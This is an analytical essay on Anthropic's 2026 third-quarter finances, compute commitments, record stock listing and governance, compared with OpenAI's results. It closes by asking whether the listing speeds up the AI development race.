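The November amendment added unaudited third-quarter results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue and operating results, and *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports the cost of compute. First-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

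| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.3 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 71% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

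The short-term purchases give some idea of what Anthropic's earlier caution cost. If this compute was twice as expensive as the same capacity under a long contract, ordering ahead would have saved $2.5 billion in the quarter and reduced compute spending from 58% of revenue to 44%. But Anthropic would have had to commit to the capacity before it knew the demand would be there. It expects to replace the short-term compute with cheaper capacity as its dedicated data centres open.

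### How an $80 billion loss used no cash

Anthropic reported net losses of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 and $23.3 billion for the third quarter. Of this $104 billion, $94 billion was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

The adjustment arose because Anthropic had raised money by selling notes that convert into shares. If an investor pays $1 billion for a note that converts into shares then worth $1 billion, and the share price triples, the company owes the investor shares worth $3 billion. It records a loss of $2 billion, although it hasn't paid anything. When the note converts, the debt disappears and the investor becomes a shareholder. The other shareholders bear the loss, because they own less of the company than if it had waited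 and sold shares at the higher price.

In the first half, Anthropic's business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used, according to Mowshowitz. Subtracting about $0.5 billion of capital expenditure gives a result consistent with Tully's figure of $3.45 billion. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, attributed the third-quarter net loss largely to computing costs, but the entire operating loss was only about 2% of the net loss.

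### From $600 billion to $900 billion

Within three weeks, published totals for Anthropic's commitments ranged from just over $600 billion to just over $900 billion. They differ mainly in what they include:

| Total | Published | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Over $600 billion | 20 October | About $450 billion of signed cloud contracts and over $160 billion of chip leases |
| $750 billion | 20 October | The same, plus up to $150 billion of deals still in negotiation |
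| Roughly $800 billion | 28 October | Mowshowitz's estimate from the prospectus |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Signed purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after 30 September |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same, updated |

The two totals from 20 October come from a draft of the prospectus that The Wall Street Journal obtained, and Parekh set out their components. The signed total then grew by almost $300 billion, more than the deals in negotiation could explain, so the later figures probably also include leases on data centre buildings. At the end of June, Anthropic had $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet started, about twice the value of the chip leases in the draft.

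None of these totals separates out the contracts that Anthropic can cancel. Tully's count of seven large contracts worth $630 billion is the best guide, and it implies that at least $440 billion is in contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel. Anthropic can cancel others, including its contracts with SpaceX and, in some circumstances, a $45 billion deal with the data centre company Nscale.

The payments are also spread over nearly twenty years. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, including the $70.7 billion due within a year. Nearly all of the other $449 billion falls between 2031 and 2045. Whether Anthropic can afford the later half depends on a market nobody can forecast, so the amount due by 2030 is a better measure of its spending discipline today.

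### What Anthropic told investors

Kahn reports that Anthropic is offering businesses discounts to sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, because its compute bills are fixed while its customers are free to leave. The contracts would make its revenue steadier but bring in less for each unit of use. About a fifth of its first-half revenue came from two customers, so losing either would hurt.

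Anthropic also worried about getting too little compute. Parekh reports that the company had asked its big cloud partners for more compute than they would provide, and that they increasingly saw it as a competitor. It has therefore turned to newer data centre companies, some with short track records. At least 47 large American data centre projects stalled or fell through in 2026. If Anthropic's capacity arrives late, it may have to keep buying expensive compute at short notice or ration its products again.

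The prospectus's account of competition is hard to reconcile with a plan to slow down. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. In November, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which Rijo explains could trigger extra safety rules. Anthropic still wouldn't slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

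A prospectus is weak evidence about what a company would do in an emergency. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety, to look like a normal company. Anthropic may therefore be more willing to slow down than it told investors, but they bought its shares on the understanding that it would keep up with its rivals.

### OpenAI's third quarter

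OpenAI gave its investors its third-quarter results on 10 November. The table compares them with Anthropic's, using figures from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The adjusted results leave out share-based pay and, for Anthropic, the donation charges.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
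|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Growth since a year earlier | about twelvefold | nearly threefold |
| Adjusted operating result | about $2.5 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

The revenue gap is smaller than it looks because the companies treat partners differently. When a cloud company sells Anthropic's models, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, whereas OpenAI records only its own cut of some such sales. OpenAI's margin improved from −150% in the second quarter, although its loss grew by $0.8 billion and still exceeded its revenue.

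Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, puts OpenAI's operating loss at 24 times Anthropic's. The figure seems to include share-based pay, which 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) puts at $2.6 billion for OpenAI. That would bring OpenAI's loss to $13.5 billion, against Anthropic's $567 million. The ratio means little, however, because Anthropic's loss is close to zero, and the company would have made a profit without the donation charges.

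Anthropic's compute spending has roughly quadrupled each year while OpenAI's has tripled, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue grew about twelvefold in the past year, so the faster growth in spending doesn't show that it had become less disciplined. OpenAI's revenue grew only about as fast as its compute spending.

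If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling, it would need about $100 billion of compute in the year after September, but only $70.7 billion of its commitments fell due in that period. Anthropic must slow the growth of its spending or sign more contracts, probably at high prices.

### The three measures again

The measures of spending discipline from the start of the year can now include OpenAI, though only roughly:

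| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments or plans, as a multiple of annualised third-quarter revenue | 13 (signed, to 2045) | 19 (planned, to 2030) |
| Money available | $146.6 billion at the end of September, including a credit line | $122 billion raised in March, and $11 billion in the autumn |
| Adjusted operating result, at the third-quarter rate | profit of $10 billion a year | loss of $44 billion a year |
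| Lowest survivable revenue to the end of 2030 | about $90 billion a year before the listing, $65 billion after | unknown |

By the first measure, Anthropic was no bolder than in June, when its purchase commitments and future leases came to at most 13 times its annualised revenue. Counting only the payments due by 2030, about seven times its revenue, makes Anthropic look much more cautious than OpenAI but exaggerates the difference, because OpenAI's $750 billion covers everything it expects to spend, while Anthropic will surely sign more contracts before 2030.

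The second measure favours Anthropic more clearly. If OpenAI had to pay all its adjusted losses in cash, the $122 billion it raised in March would last less than three years. Anthropic's operations nearly covered their own costs, so it could keep its reserves for future commitments.

Before the listing, Anthropic's lowest survivable revenue was about $90 billion a year, a third more than its annualised revenue of $68 billion, so it needed to keep growing. Apart from compute and expenses that used no cash, its operating costs were about $4.5 billion in the third quarter, or $18 billion a year. Together with its commitments, these costs come to about $528 billion by the end of 2030. Subtracting the $146.6 billion it had available leaves $381 billion to earn in four and a quarter years.

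Anthropic's listing and a private placement of shares then raised $107 billion. If all of it went to the company, the revenue Anthropic needs to meet its existing commitments until 2031 falls to about $65 billion a year, which it could cover even if its revenue never grew again. This seems to satisfy Amodei's rule of preparing for a 10th percentile outcome, unless revenue falls. The estimate is too pessimistic in treating every commitment as binding, but it also assumes that Anthropic makes no new hires or orders.

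OpenAI hasn't published how much of its planned spending it could cancel, so outsiders can't make the same calculation for it. In July it expected to burn $278 billion of cash, about twice what it raised in March and the autumn. Its plan therefore depends much more than Anthropic's on investors staying confident.

### Falling shares and a record listing

Investors were becoming less confident as Anthropic prepared to sell its shares. On 5 November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors worried about how companies would finance AI and what they would earn from it. They also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. An index of chipmakers' shares lost a quarter of its value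 over October and November, and technology shares fell again on 4 December.

Anthropic's own results gave some reason for concern. Its revenue had grown 144% in the second quarter, but only a third as fast in the next. Parekh reports that Microsoft and Meta had cut their spending on Claude, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's models had been weak for a time compared with OpenAI's. But Anthropic's existing customers were still spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

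Price cuts explain only a little of the slowdown. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%. But Anthropic and OpenAI made large cuts in September, so most of their effect will appear in the fourth quarter. Lower prices also shrink the margins that let a company buy compute cautiously.

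In mid-November, Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, alongside a private placement of $26 billion, which would have raised at most $90 billion. It raised $107 billion, in what Pejic calls the largest stock exchange debut ever. This valued the company at $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion that Pejic says people had expected, but slightly more than the $1.4 trillion Anthropic was aiming for in November, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The shares rose on the first day, slumped, and then climbed from about $82 to more than $110 in the week to 1 December.

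The fall in AI shares therefore didn't cut Anthropic off from funding. It may have made investors more selective, which would favor the developer with the stronger accounts over the one that most needed funding.

### A harder path for OpenAI

OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027. It is raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had raised the first $11 billion by November. Pejic argues that it is in a "down-round trap", meaning that it could go public only at a much lower valuation than private investors had accepted.

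The lower a company's valuation, the more of itself it must sell to raise the same amount. Raising $100 billion means selling 8% of a company valued at $1.25 trillion, but 16% at half that valuation. Anthropic raised $107 billion by selling only about 7% of the company. A fall in OpenAI's valuation would also make its shares less attractive to staff and might frighten its suppliers.

Pejic goes too far in concluding that only Anthropic and Google are still in contention. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than Anthropic's in the third quarter, and its business customers' spending doubled. By December, Anthropic's shares were trading about 40% above the top of the range it had first proposed. If they stay there, they could make an OpenAI listing easier, although Pejic thinks Anthropic's listing was too lukewarm to help OpenAI.

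The listing allows Anthropic to try the kind of price war Bolton and Scharfstein describe, in which a rich company outlasts a rival that depends on investors. But so far OpenAI has been cutting prices aggressively to win back customers, even though it can least afford to.

### What shareholders can't do

Anthropic's public shareholders have very little power to press it for quick profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people it affects and its mission of developing AI responsibly.

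This arrangement lets Anthropic delay a model without fearing that shareholders will replace its leaders. Shareholders can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and pay staff. Founder control also means that shareholders couldn't stop Anthropic if they thought it was spending too much or moving too fast. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

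Anthropic will also have to publish quarterly accounts. It could be tempted to bring releases forward to improve its results, though its founders can safely ignore a bad quarter. The accounts would also show rivals roughly how much it was spending on compute. This could slightly shorten the time it takes to notice a rival's restraint, a delay that matters in Fudenberg and Koh's models. But a company can change what it uses compute for without changing how much it spends.

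### Does the listing speed up the race?

Money can buy faster research if a developer spends it on compute for experiments. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. In response, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that AI's share is less than half once we count the extra research compute that Anthropic had reason to buy. The argument uses a model in which

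research progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Doubling research compute alone would then speed up progress by about 37%. Doubling the work of researchers and their AI tools as well would double the pace of progress. If this is right, the $107 billion could speed up Anthropic's research considerably, and a limit on research compute would slow it.

Anthropic may not be able to turn the money from its listing into compute quickly. Epoch AI argued in August, before the listing, that financing was unlikely to limit developers' compute in the near future. Lenders were willing to finance Anthropic's expansion, but its cloud partners were refusing to supply as much compute as it wanted. When chips and sites are scarce, extra money mostly lets one developer outbid another. Anthropic might then move faster and its rivals more slowly, with little change in the industry's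 total compute.

The Center for AI Safety's statement against Anthropic appeared on 18 November, the day Anthropic was due to set its share price. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The business plan in the prospectus gives some support to the statement's charge that Anthropic was racing to build self-improving AI. But the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so we can't infer from their number whether they thought the listing would make the race more dangerous.

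Anthropic had already answered much of this criticism. Kaplan had argued against stopping alone, and Amodei had called for rules that would slow every leading developer. These arguments don't explain why Anthropic needed to raise so much money, but a company that wants to stay at the frontier until such rules exist has an obvious use for the money.

The listing could slow the race because a company with large reserves can afford to wait. Anthropic no longer needs every new model to bring in revenue immediately, and Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that such patience can make a firm more willing to pace its development. Anthropic has also told investors how its safety policy works, and it could face lawsuits if it misled them. Both the reserves and the legal risk make waiting easier, but neither gives Anthropic a reason to wait while it believes that its rivals won't.

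OpenAI's response may matter more. If OpenAI must impress investors to keep raising money, the success of Anthropic's listing gives it more reason to release models quickly and accept risks that a richer company would avoid. Yet OpenAI began its eleven-day training pause in September, near the end of a quarter in which it lost $10.9 billion.
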